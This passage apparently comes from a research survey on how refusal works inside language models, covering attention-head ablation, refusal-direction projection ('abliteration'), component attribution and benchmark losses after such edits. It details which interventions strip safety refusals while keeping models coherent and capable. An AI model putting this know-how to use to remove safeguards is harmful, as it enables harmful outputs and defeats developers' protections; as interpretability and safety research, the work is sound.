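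### Removals that leave refusal intact

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (May 2026) reported an experiment in which removing heads had almost no effect. They ranked heads by how much of their attention went to the system prompt while the model was writing its reply, reasoning that a model needs to read its safety instructions to follow them. They then zeroed the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 heads in three models and tested each on 50 harmful requests.

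| Model | Refusals before removal | Refusals lost with 20 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 49 | 1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 50 | 0 |

The results were the same for 5, 10 and 15 heads. Removing 20 random heads changed no refusals. The samples are small but large enough to rule out an effect like the one in Llama-2. With one lost refusal in 49, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate reaches only about 11 percent, whereas flattening a single head in Llama-2 made a difference of around 60 points.

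Srivastava and Panda conclude that the rest of the network compensates for the missing heads. The removal test is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that these heads never contributed much to refusal. A head can attend to the system prompt without helping the model recognise a harmful request, and Llama-2 refused without a system prompt in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

If the count includes the start-of-text token, the ranking may also favour idle heads that attend to it, and switching those off would change very little.

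Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested every head, which avoided the problem of ranking them. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers of 12 heads, and removing any one of these 336 heads left its refusals unchanged. Kwon confirmed that the removals affected the model by checking that they changed the scores for the next word. Removing all the heads in a layer at once usually made no difference to refusal. Kwon also tested single components in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium and found none whose removal selectively stopped refusal.

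Larger removals brought the refusal count to zero, but only by destroying the output. When Kwon removed the first attention layer, or all of them, the model produced gibberish. With no attention at all, it printed the same string for every prompt, harmful or harmless. Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so none of these replies counted as refusals, but reading them showed that the model had not complied with anything.

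### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads reduce refusal, so removing them should make a model refuse more. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found evidence of this in reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's last-layer activations whether it would refuse, then applied it to every token of the chain of thought.

In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed formatting that ends the chain of thought. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

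The closing tokens are the same for every request, so attention must carry any difference between requests forward from earlier tokens. Yin and colleagues therefore gave the classifier each head's output separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off the 3 percent that lowered it most brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent on two test sets. Before any edit, two distilled models in the study had rates of 19 to 38 percent.

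This is good evidence that the heads affect harmful output, but weaker evidence that removing them restores refusal. The judge, Llama Guard 4, can rate gibberish as safe, so damage to the model could look like an improvement. The researchers knew that removing many heads could make the output collapse, so they removed only 3 percent of heads when generating text and rescaled the activations to keep their size stable.

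They also report that removing 10 percent of heads more than doubled the classifier's refusal score. This is limited evidence, because they had chosen heads that lowered that same score. Counting actual refusals to both harmless and harmful requests would be a better test.

Heads that suppress refusal may also have weakened the effect that Huang and colleagues measured. Their ranking ignores the sign of a head's output, so it could have included some of these heads.

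### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Basis for choosing heads | Heads off | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Change in the first word or in last-layer activations | 1 to 5 | Flattening | Much less refusal in Llama-2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same | 1 to 5 | Zeroing | Little change, except with several heads chosen per request |
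| Huang and colleagues | Output along r | Up to 200 | Zeroing | Much less refusal |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained switches | 91 | Zeroing | Much less refusal |
| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt | 5 to 20 | Zeroing | Almost no change |
| Kwon | Every head in turn | 1 | Removal | No change |
| Yin and colleagues | Lowering of the refusal score | 3% | Zeroing with rescaling | Fewer harmful answers |

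The number of heads alone cannot explain the conflicting results, because flattening one head in Llama-2 had a far greater effect than zeroing 20 heads in Llama-3. The number could still matter among the zeroing experiments, where removing 20 heads or fewer usually did little and removing 50 or more did a lot. The exception is Llama-2 with heads chosen for each request, where removing three was enough. However, the successful large removals also used better ways of choosing heads, and nobody has zeroed 50 or 90 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt. The existing results therefore can't separate the effect of the number of heads from the effect of how researchers chose them.

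Llama-3 8B provides the best comparison between studies because Huang and colleagues zeroed heads in it, as did Srivastava and Panda. The two studies got opposite results, which can't be due to the model or the operation. The choice of heads is a plausible cause, because output along r is directly related to refusal and attention to the system prompt is not.

But the two experiments also differed in the number of heads, the test requests and the judge. Srivastava and Panda kept a system prompt, which could itself have preserved refusals, as Llama-2's default safety prompt did in the founding study.

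Only Zhou and colleagues compared zeroing and flattening in the same model with the same requests and judge. For fixed heads, one operation produced a change of about 65 points and the other almost none, which is the clearest contrast in this literature. However, they used each operation to choose the heads it was tested on, so both the operation and the heads varied.

Comparing flattening and zeroing on the same head would also show whether flattening works by removing a refusal signal. If flattening the important head in Llama-2 stops refusals but zeroing it doesn't, the flattened head's new output must be the cause.

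Llama-2 and Vicuna share a base model and many of the same important heads, but flattening a fixed set of heads had a much smaller effect in Vicuna. The share of harmful requests it answered rose by an average of 11 points on MaliciousInstruct and 33 on JailbreakBench, compared with 68 and 63 in Llama-2. Later training therefore seems to affect how much refusal depends on a few heads. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests to begin with, which left less room for an increase.

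Model size probably doesn't explain the conflict. Removing single heads failed in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and removing single components failed in one with 14 billion, while Llama-2 is between them with 7 billion. But Kwon did not report flattening any heads, so Qwen and Phi-3 might also have a head that matters as much as the one in Llama-2.

The choice of judge affects the exact percentages, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the results conflict. Phrase lists count gibberish as compliance, which would make an effect look larger, so this can't explain why Srivastava and Panda found almost no change. A phrase list could have hidden an effect only if the models had begun to comply while still apologising or adding warnings. Some of this may have happened, but Zhou and colleagues also used a phrase list and found a large effect. Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues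 found large effects with Llama Guard, so the positive results do not depend on phrase lists.

Self-repair, in which other components compensate for missing heads, would explain why removing a few heads fails and removing many works in most of the zeroing experiments. It would also explain why Kwon could remove a whole layer's heads without affecting refusal. But the same pattern would appear without compensation if the refusal signal were spread over many heads and were stronger than the model needs to refuse.

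Suppose a model refuses whenever the total along r is above 6 units. In the earlier example, the total was 9.7 and head B contributed 2.2. Removing head B leaves 7.5 units, so the model still refuses every time, although it has lost nearly a quarter of the signal and nothing has replaced it. A continuous measure, such as the difference between the scores of "Sorry" and "Sure" in the 2023 experiment, can detect this loss even though the refusal rate doesn't change.

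Measuring the residual stream's component along the refusal direction r after each removal of heads would distinguish three explanations for an unchanged refusal rate. If the heads never contributed to this component, it would stay the same throughout. If the model had more signal than it needed to refuse, the component would fall and stay lower. If later parts of the model compensated, it would fall just after the missing heads and recover in later layers.

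## Measurements of which parts of a model write refusal

The results of removing attention heads would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how much of the refusal signal each component supplies. They can measure this without removing anything, because the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs.

### Direct attribution

The method, which Arditi and colleagues call direct feature attribution, projects each component's output onto the refusal direction r and compares the results. A component that adds the vector h to the residual stream contributes rᵀh, and the contributions of all the components add up to the stream's total along r.

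By this measure, a component that writes the same amount along r on every request can make a large contribution, although it does nothing to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* therefore uses a difference. For each component, the researchers subtracted its average output on harmless requests from its average output on harmful ones, which gives a vector d. They then calculated

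share = (d · R) / (R · R)

where R is the difference in means for the whole stream, before rescaling to length 1. Since R is the sum of all the d's, the shares of all the components add up to 1. A component that writes less along r on harmful requests than on harmless ones has a negative share.

The table applies both measures to the earlier example of three heads and an MLP, with invented values for a typical harmless request.

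| Writer | Along r, harmful | Along r, harmless | Share of harmful total | Share of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 1 | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Head B | 2.2 | 0.2 | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Head C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| MLP | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25.8% | 0% |
| Sum | 9.7 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% |

The MLP supplies a quarter of the refusal signal on a harmful request but none of the difference in that signal between harmful and harmless requests. Real MLPs can come close to this. In the four models that *Component and Dimension Sparsity* covers, MLPs generally wrote towards refusal about equally on both kinds of request. Several attention modules wrote towards refusal on harmful requests but wrote nothing, or wrote against refusal, on harmless ones.

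Attribution also has to account for any rescaling between a component and the residual stream. OLMo-3-7B, for example, normalises each module's output before adding it to the stream. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* left out this normalisation, the contributions added up to about three times the true total. Including it brought the sum to 0.9999 of the total and raised the MLPs' share from 23 to 38 percent.

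### How concentrated the signal is

Arditi and colleagues used attribution to find the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that wrote most strongly along r on harmful requests. They then added an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to stop the model refusing, to 128 harmful requests. The eight heads' output along r fell sharply, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes of the same length had much less effect. These heads' output along r therefore rises and falls with refusal, at least for one suffix in one small model, but this does not show that the model needs them to refuse.

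*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* ranks the heads in OLMo-3-7B by how specifically they write along r. The top head supplied 11.7 percent of the heads' refusal-specific signal and the top ten supplied 45 percent, but it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. The spread was similarly wide in Llama-3.1-8B, where MLPs contributed 30 percent of the total, compared with 38 percent in OLMo-3-7B.

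These percentages are shares of different totals, because the heads' figures leave out the MLPs. If OLMo's heads supply the other 62 percent of the total signal, switching off the top ten would directly remove roughly 28 percent of it (0.45 × 62), and switching off all 67 would directly remove about half. This fits the experiments in which removing 20 heads or fewer usually did little, although those experiments used other models and mostly chose their heads in other ways.

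Weight projection edits every head, so a wide spread of refusal across heads does not hinder it, but a suitable direction may be harder to find in some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt coherently reversed only 4 percent of refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a direction averaged over the chain of thought stopped 88 percent, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had much more success with the same model on their 24 requests, so the choice of direction or of requests probably matters a lot.

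*Component and Dimension Sparsity* measures the contributions of whole attention modules and MLPs instead of single heads. In all four of its models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Mini and Mistral Small 3.2), the largest single contributions came from attention. The MLPs contributed smaller amounts across more layers, and two of Qwen3-4B's MLPs had negative shares.

The researchers also looked for a small set of components that was enough for the edit to work. They first projected r out of every component before the layer where they had measured r, then dropped components from the edit as long as the model kept complying. The remaining sets contained 28 to 48 percent of the components and had 88 to 101 percent of the effect of removing r from the stream at that layer.

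Across the four models, 32 of the 45 components in these sets were MLPs, even though attention made the largest single contributions. An edit confined to attention would miss all 32. MLPs may be so common in these sets because their steady output along r brings the total closer to the level at which the model refuses. In the example, the MLP's 2.5 units don't help separate the two kinds of request, but removing them lowers a harmful request's total from 9.7 to 7.2.

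### Why a large share does not make a component necessary

Attribution shows where a signal comes from, but not what the model would do without it. The sets in *Component and Dimension Sparsity* accounted for 50 to 63 percent of R, yet editing them had nearly the full effect. The rest of the difference remained in the residual stream but was not enough to keep the model refusing.

The same study tested single components by leaving them out of the edit one at a time. At the start of the search, when the edit covered many components, this made almost no difference. Even leaving out the attention module with the largest share did not restore refusal.

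A component with a small share can still matter. The two MLPs in Qwen3-4B had negative shares, but leaving either out of the final edit lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* removed the stream's whole component along r after layer 16 of OLMo-3-7B, for every token. This cancelled everything the earlier heads and MLPs had written along r. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78 percent. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly complied with 17, all in coherent text. Removing random directions changed none of its decisions, so r mattered, but removing it at one layer did not turn refusal off.

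Later layers may have written along r again. Setting the component to zero instead of its normal value on harmless requests may also have disturbed the model. In a slightly different test format, a weight edit based on layer 19 reduced refusals of the same requests from 57.5 percent to zero.

### Late MLPs and the words of a refusal

All these shares include only components up to the layer where the researchers measured r, which was near the middle of each network. They exclude components in later layers, however much those components contribute to the reply.

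Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured every layer and found that MLPs contributed more than attention. They studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each consisting of a base model and the chat model made from it. Instead of projecting onto r, they converted the stream into word scores before and after each module, as the model itself does after its last layer, and calculated

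refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

A module's contribution is the average change in this number on harmful requests minus the average change on harmless ones. MLPs had a larger net contribution than attention modules in all 18 chat models. Training the base models to chat increased the MLPs' contribution in every pair and the attention modules' contribution in 12 pairs. It also moved the MLPs' contribution towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive contributions in base models and 64 percent in chat models.

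| Study | Measure | Layers covered | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* | Output along r | Up to layer 16 of 32 | Attention, about 62% |
| *Component and Dimension Sparsity* | Difference along r | Up to the middle | Attention, for the largest single contributions |
| Weng and colleagues | Change in word scores | All | MLPs, mostly in late layers |

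The three results are compatible. Attention could supply most of the signal along r by the middle of the network, and late MLPs could then turn it into the words of a refusal. Attention's net contribution was low in Weng and colleagues' data because its negative contributions outweighed its positive ones, even in chat models. A single attention module could still make a large positive contribution.

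Part of the difference may come from the measure. Word scores are most meaningful near the last layer, so they would barely reflect a refusal signal that earlier layers store in another form. The MLPs would then seem to contribute later than they do.

Weng and colleagues also tested how attention modules and MLPs are connected. Altering early attention outputs changed the refusal evidence at the end of the network. Resetting the later MLPs' outputs to their original values undid much of that change, while resetting later attention outputs undid substantially less. Much of attention's influence on refusal therefore passes through MLPs, and direct attribution assigns that part to the MLPs.

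Both edits could therefore stop a model from refusing by removing the signal that late MLPs respond to, without changing the parts that determine the words. This is an inference, since Weng and colleagues did not study edited models.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Chat models also decline questions they cannot answer, such as ones about a person who does not exist. If these refusals use the same signal as safety refusals, an edit aimed at safety refusals could make a model invent answers.

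*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tests whether the two kinds of refusal share a signal, using 213 sets of four matched questions. Each set has one question that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and a version of each that it can answer. The first might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, and the second for the number of a real private individual. The researchers calculated a difference in means for each kind of refusal in three chat models and in versions of those models trained further in both kinds.

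At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. By the earlier formula, 1 − c², projecting out the safety direction would leave 37 to 51 percent of the knowledge-refusal signal at that layer. An abliterated model should therefore admit ignorance less often, but not lose the ability completely. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that many refusals unrelated to safety remained after removing the safety direction.

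A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The researchers conclude that a model first determines that it will refuse and then, in its last layers, determines the reason. The shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

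The effect of attention-head ablation on knowledge refusals is less clear. The study switched off only heads that write the part of the signal specific to knowledge refusals. It did not test whether the heads behind safety refusals also write the part that both kinds of refusal share. If they do, switching them off would weaken both kinds.

### Whether an edited model still registers harm

A model could recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction that represents harmfulness and differs from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) also reports that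 the two directions are separable.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated the harmfulness test with mixed success. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It reversed 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's judgements at first, but none in a stricter version that included random directions as a control.

The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on where researchers measure them. In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction measured at the end of the request had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction measured at a later token. When both were measured at the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977, largely because the researchers had calculated them from overlapping sets of requests. Taken at face value, these figures mean that projecting out the refusal direction would leave 97 percent of the harmfulness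 signal in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Abliteration usually takes the refusal direction from the formatting tokens after the request, so the first case is closer to normal practice.

In OLMo-3-7B, refusal depends partly on the model's harmfulness signal and partly on other information about the request. When the researcher swapped internal activity between matched harmful and harmless requests, swapping only the part along the harmfulness direction changed the refusal signal about a third as much as a full swap did.

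Three experiments come close to testing whether an edited model still represents harmfulness internally. In the first, Zhao and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of projection, and found that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness. Using that representation to detect unsafe requests still worked about as well as, or better than, using the specialised model Llama Guard 3.

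*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to detect different kinds of harm. The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the recorded activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were still highly accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, so information about harm extends well beyond a single direction. But because the researchers edited recorded activations, the test doesn't measure how later layers would respond in a running model. The original probes for the residual stream also usually did poorly on requests from HarmBench, which suggests that they had partly learned the style of their training questions.

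Only the third experiment, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined models after projecting out the refusal direction, and it measured moral content instead of harmfulness. Probes detected moral content with 100 percent accuracy before and after the edit in OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This rules out a large loss of information about moral content, but a small loss might not have lowered the probes' accuracy.

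The edited models also judged 48 moral scenarios. Accuracy changed little in OLMo and Qwen, but fell from 75 to 60 percent in Llama. Comparable edits along random directions left Llama's accuracy at about 75 percent. A half-strength edit lowered it by 8 points, although the model still refused 90 percent of harmful requests. A probe can therefore detect moral information in a model that has become worse at using it, and the same could be true of information about harmfulness.

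On this evidence, a model probably still detects harm after weight projection, but none of these experiments measured this directly. Attention-head ablation might be more likely to remove that ability. Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness more easily in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, especially in early layers, and the most important heads that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2 were also mainly in early layers. If those heads extract the harmful content of a request, ablating one may make the model comply because it can no longer detect the harm.

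## Ability and coherence after each kind of edit

Weight projection and attention-head ablation could each lower a model's refusal rate by making the model worse at everything. Researchers check for this by running benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, before and after the edit. Many such results exist for weight projection, but far fewer exist for head ablation, where most of the evidence comes from reading the model's output.

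### The first benchmarks

Arditi and colleagues published the first results in 2024. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains school maths word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The table shows how many points the largest model of each family gained or lost after weight projection.

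| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, no score changed by more than 1.5 points, and seven of the fifteen rose, so these changes look like chance. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 2.1 points on average.

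TruthfulQA may differ because some of its categories, such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, are close to what models learn to refuse. A good answer to a question about a conspiracy theory often declines to go along with the question, as a refusal does. If both depend partly on the refusal direction r, projecting it out would weaken both. Arditi and colleagues offer the closeness to refusal only as an intuitive explanation, but they cite a study in which TruthfulQA scores fell after fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour. The drop therefore probably comes from losing refusal, whichever method removes it. The overlap between safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge could add to the drop, since a model that admits ignorance less often should repeat more misconceptions.

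These benchmarks may understate the damage in ordinary use. Following a public leaderboard's practice, Arditi and colleagues left out the chat format, so the prompts lacked the formatting tokens they had used to calculate r. They also say that every coherence measure they used is flawed in some way.

### Mathematics

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (December 2025) found a much larger loss. It compared several abliteration tools and gives benchmark scores for three of them, on three models before and after the edit. Heretic tries many versions of an edit and keeps the best, while DECCP and ErisForge calculate one edit and apply it. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

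| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Heretic's edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score by 18.8 points. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so chance cannot explain this drop, although it could explain DECCP's gain of 1.5 points. Heretic's version of Yi lost only about 1.5 points on MMLU and about the same on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

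Word problems may be more fragile because they take several steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If every problem took five steps, a score of 70.9 percent would correspond to 93.4 percent accuracy per step, and 52.1 percent to 87.8 percent, so a loss of less than 6 points per step would produce the whole drop.

The paper suggests instead that mathematical reasoning and refusal may share parts of the network. If they do, it is odd that DECCP and ErisForge left Yi's maths intact. Perhaps these tools also left more of its refusals intact, but the paper reports refusal rates only for Heretic. It recommends that future studies compare tools at equal refusal rates.

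### Programming and the cost of a fuller edit

In November 2026, Young tested 42 edited versions of ten models on five benchmarks. Projecting out directions produced 32 of the versions, and ARA, which optimises a change to each matrix, produced the other 10. The benchmarks covered knowledge (MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval) and writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP). Unlike the 2024 tests, they used the chat format.

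The average change over the five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. At most 0.6 percent of any model's replies were empty, repetitive or unprintable. Most of these edits therefore did little general damage, though an average can hide a large loss on one test, such as the 13.2 points OLMo-2-32B lost on MBPP after ARA. Young switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results can't confirm or rule out the loss of reasoning ability that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw after removing r.

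The gain-corrected edit, the more complete projection for models that normalise each module's output, caused the largest losses. Gemma-4-31B lost an average of 21.4 points and OLMo-2-32B lost an average of 8.1.

| Benchmark | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −53.0 | −13.4 |
| MBPP | −33.6 | −19.2 |
| IFEval | −10.4 | Within 8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | −9.7 | Within 8 points |
| GSM8K | About 0 | Within 8 points |

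Gemma's GSM8K score is calculated from its other four scores and the average. Gemma's school maths hardly changed while its programming collapsed, so mathematics is not always the first ability to decline. The number of steps doesn't explain this pattern, because GSM8K problems also take several steps. Which abilities an edit damages seems to depend on both the model and the edit.

The correction that caused these losses lowered the refusal rate by a further 19.9 points in Gemma-4-31B but only 3.1 in OLMo-2-32B. In two other models, it lowered refusal and changed no benchmark score by more than 8 points.

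Removing more refusal does not have to reduce ability. Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original model, and their average ability stayed within one point of the original's.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Benchmarks are slow to run, so abliteration tools usually estimate damage with KL divergence. For one prompt, let P be the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q the edited model's. The divergence is

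KL = Σ P log(P / Q)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Heretic averages it over 100 harmless prompts, but only for the first token of each reply. *Comparative Analysis* treats a value below 0.1 as excellent preservation and a value above 1 as a significant shift.

The first token is weak evidence about the rest of the answer. An edited model could begin a maths solution with "To", exactly as before, and then get the arithmetic wrong, and the divergence would be zero. The divergence can also be high when every answer is as good as before. Suppose the original model begins with "Sure" 90 percent of the time and "Here" 10 percent, and the edit swaps these figures. The divergence is then 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76.

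The three models that Heretic edited show the same mismatch.

| Model | First-token KL | Change in GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | −4.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | −18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | −0.2 |

DeepSeek-7B had the smallest divergence but lost 4.5 points, while Mistral-7B had the largest and lost almost nothing. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Young also found no relationship across 56 edited models, where the rank correlation between first-token KL divergence and the change in ability was −0.03. Young had accepted only edits with a divergence of at most 0.1, so this result does not rule out a relationship at higher values. The usual limit offers little protection against lost ability, since the edits that lowered ability by 21.4 and 8.1 points both met it.

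In *Comparative Analysis*, the models with the highest divergence after Heretic's edit also tended to refuse the most requests (a correlation of 0.87 across eight models), so a high divergence does not show that the edit worked. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had a divergence of 1.646 and still refused 42 of 100 harmful requests.

Young also used a measure that covers whole answers. The original model first answered 350 harmless prompts. Young then calculated how likely each model was to produce those same answers, token by token, and averaged

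log p(original) − log p(edited)

over all the tokens. The results ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. At 0.279, the edited model typically gives each token about 76 percent of the probability that the original gave it, because e^(−0.279) is 0.76.

This measure had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability, so edits that changed whole answers more tended to reduce ability more. But a larger difference doesn't always mean lost ability, because a model can word an answer differently and still get it right. The four published models that refused less than Young's best edits also differed more from their originals (0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's edits), yet they lost almost no ability.

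### Coherence after switching off heads

Huang and colleagues found that ablating 200 heads left the output too short or incoherent to assess. That is about 20 percent of the heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, and about 26 percent in Qwen2 7B, which has fewer heads.

The damage appeared earlier in Qwen. Its "not sure what you mean" replies rose from none with 50 heads ablated to 36 percent with 150 and 46 percent with 200. All of the requests were harmful, so these figures don't show whether Qwen had trouble understanding requests in general. Giving the same edited model 50 harmless requests would show whether it did.

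With 50 attention heads switched off, the models were often still coherent and gave more harmful answers. But coherence is a low standard, because a model can write fluently and be wrong. Huang and colleagues published scores for MMLU, GSM8K and five other benchmarks, but for models they had retrained to spread refusal over more heads, tested with every head working. Those scores don't measure how switching heads off affects ability.

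Few benchmark results are available for smaller removals. When Yu and colleagues switched off 91 heads in Llama-3.1 8B, it lost more general knowledge than after their edits to neurons. Zhou and colleagues needed to flatten only one head in Llama-2, which should do less damage, but some of the replies they print only repeat the system prompt.

More direct evidence comes from models that accept images as well as text. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the output of individual heads to find the ones most informative about safety, then set those heads to zero. Removing more heads made the model more vulnerable. With 64 heads removed, its score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images and text, dropped significantly.

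Removing random heads also lowered the MM-Vet score substantially, so the loss of ability may have little to do with safety heads in particular. But removing random heads made the model reject more requests, while removing the safety heads made it more vulnerable, so general damage doesn't explain the weakened safety. Such damage could even increase refusals, as it may have done in Qwen, where some of the confused replies read like refusals.

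### Willingness and ability

A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to do what the user asks. The two can be separated with a simple product:

success rate = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Removing refusal makes the model comply with more requests, but its ability to carry them out still limits the success rate. That ability falls if the edit damages the model.

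*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori et al., 2026) measured both factors in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model. The researchers asked each model to rewrite safe Python code to include a common database vulnerability. Such code is useful for training software that detects vulnerabilities, but safety-trained models often refuse to write it. Three automatic detectors checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything they flagged. The ranges in the table cover two collections of code.

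| Model size | Refused before abliteration | Succeeded after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5–73% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

The largest model went from refusing every request to completing about nine in ten. It must already have had the ability, since abliteration doesn't teach a model anything about databases. The smallest model had hardly refused before the edit, so there was little refusal to remove, and it still failed on most requests afterward. The 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the one twice its size, so ability did not keep rising with size.

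More than 93 percent of the abliterated models' code was syntactically valid, which suggests that the edit did little harm to basic programming. But the researchers had partly selected for this. They accepted an edited model only if it refused at most 5 percent of harmful test prompts, predicted harmless text almost as well as the original, and wrote plausible Python. If a model failed, they changed the settings and tried again. The result therefore shows that a good edit is possible, but is weaker evidence of what a typical edit does.

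David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, found a much smaller benefit in smaller models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. Their test had 10 requests for misuse, 20 general tasks and 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. They projected the refusal direction out of the activations while the models ran, and compared this with fine-tuning. Security scores run from 0 to 1, and unsafe compliance is the share of misuse requests that the models fulfilled.

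| Condition | Security score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Four directions removed | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Removing one direction made the models nearly five times as likely to comply with misuse requests but barely improved their security work. If they attempted every task after the edit and the quality of their attempts did not change, they were already attempting 92 percent of the tasks before it (0.46 / 0.50). Refusal would then account for only a small part of their failures on these tasks.

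The other conditions support this reading. Removing four directions raised the security score just as much without increasing unsafe compliance, so the small improvement did not depend on making the models less likely to refuse misuse. Fine-tuning on security tasks nearly doubled the score, which suggests that the models mainly lacked skill. Some of that gain may come from learning the style of answer that scores well on the test, because the researchers generated the training examples for the same kinds of task.

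The unsafe compliance rates of 0.10 and 0.47 are imprecise because the test used only ten misuse requests for each of three models. They would be 3 and 14 replies out of 30. The increase is still too large to dismiss as chance, but a bigger test could give quite different rates.

The quality of a model's answers to harmful requests is harder to measure, because researchers cannot safely try out most of those answers. In Young's main experiments, a classifier rated 75 percent of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful and the rest as not harmful. Young cites Nikolić and colleagues, who used models trained to refuse harmless topics, where answers are safe to check. Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of these answers by up to 92 percent. A jailbreak changes the prompt instead of the model, so this figure does not apply to either edit, but the same test would work for both.

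### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would apply weight projection and head ablation to the same model, adjusting the strength of the projection and the number of heads ablated until both edits reduced refusal by the same amount, as measured by the same judge on the same requests. Benchmarks would then show which edit reduced ability more. The judge would have to count only coherent answers as successes, because counting gibberish or expressions of confusion would distort the match.

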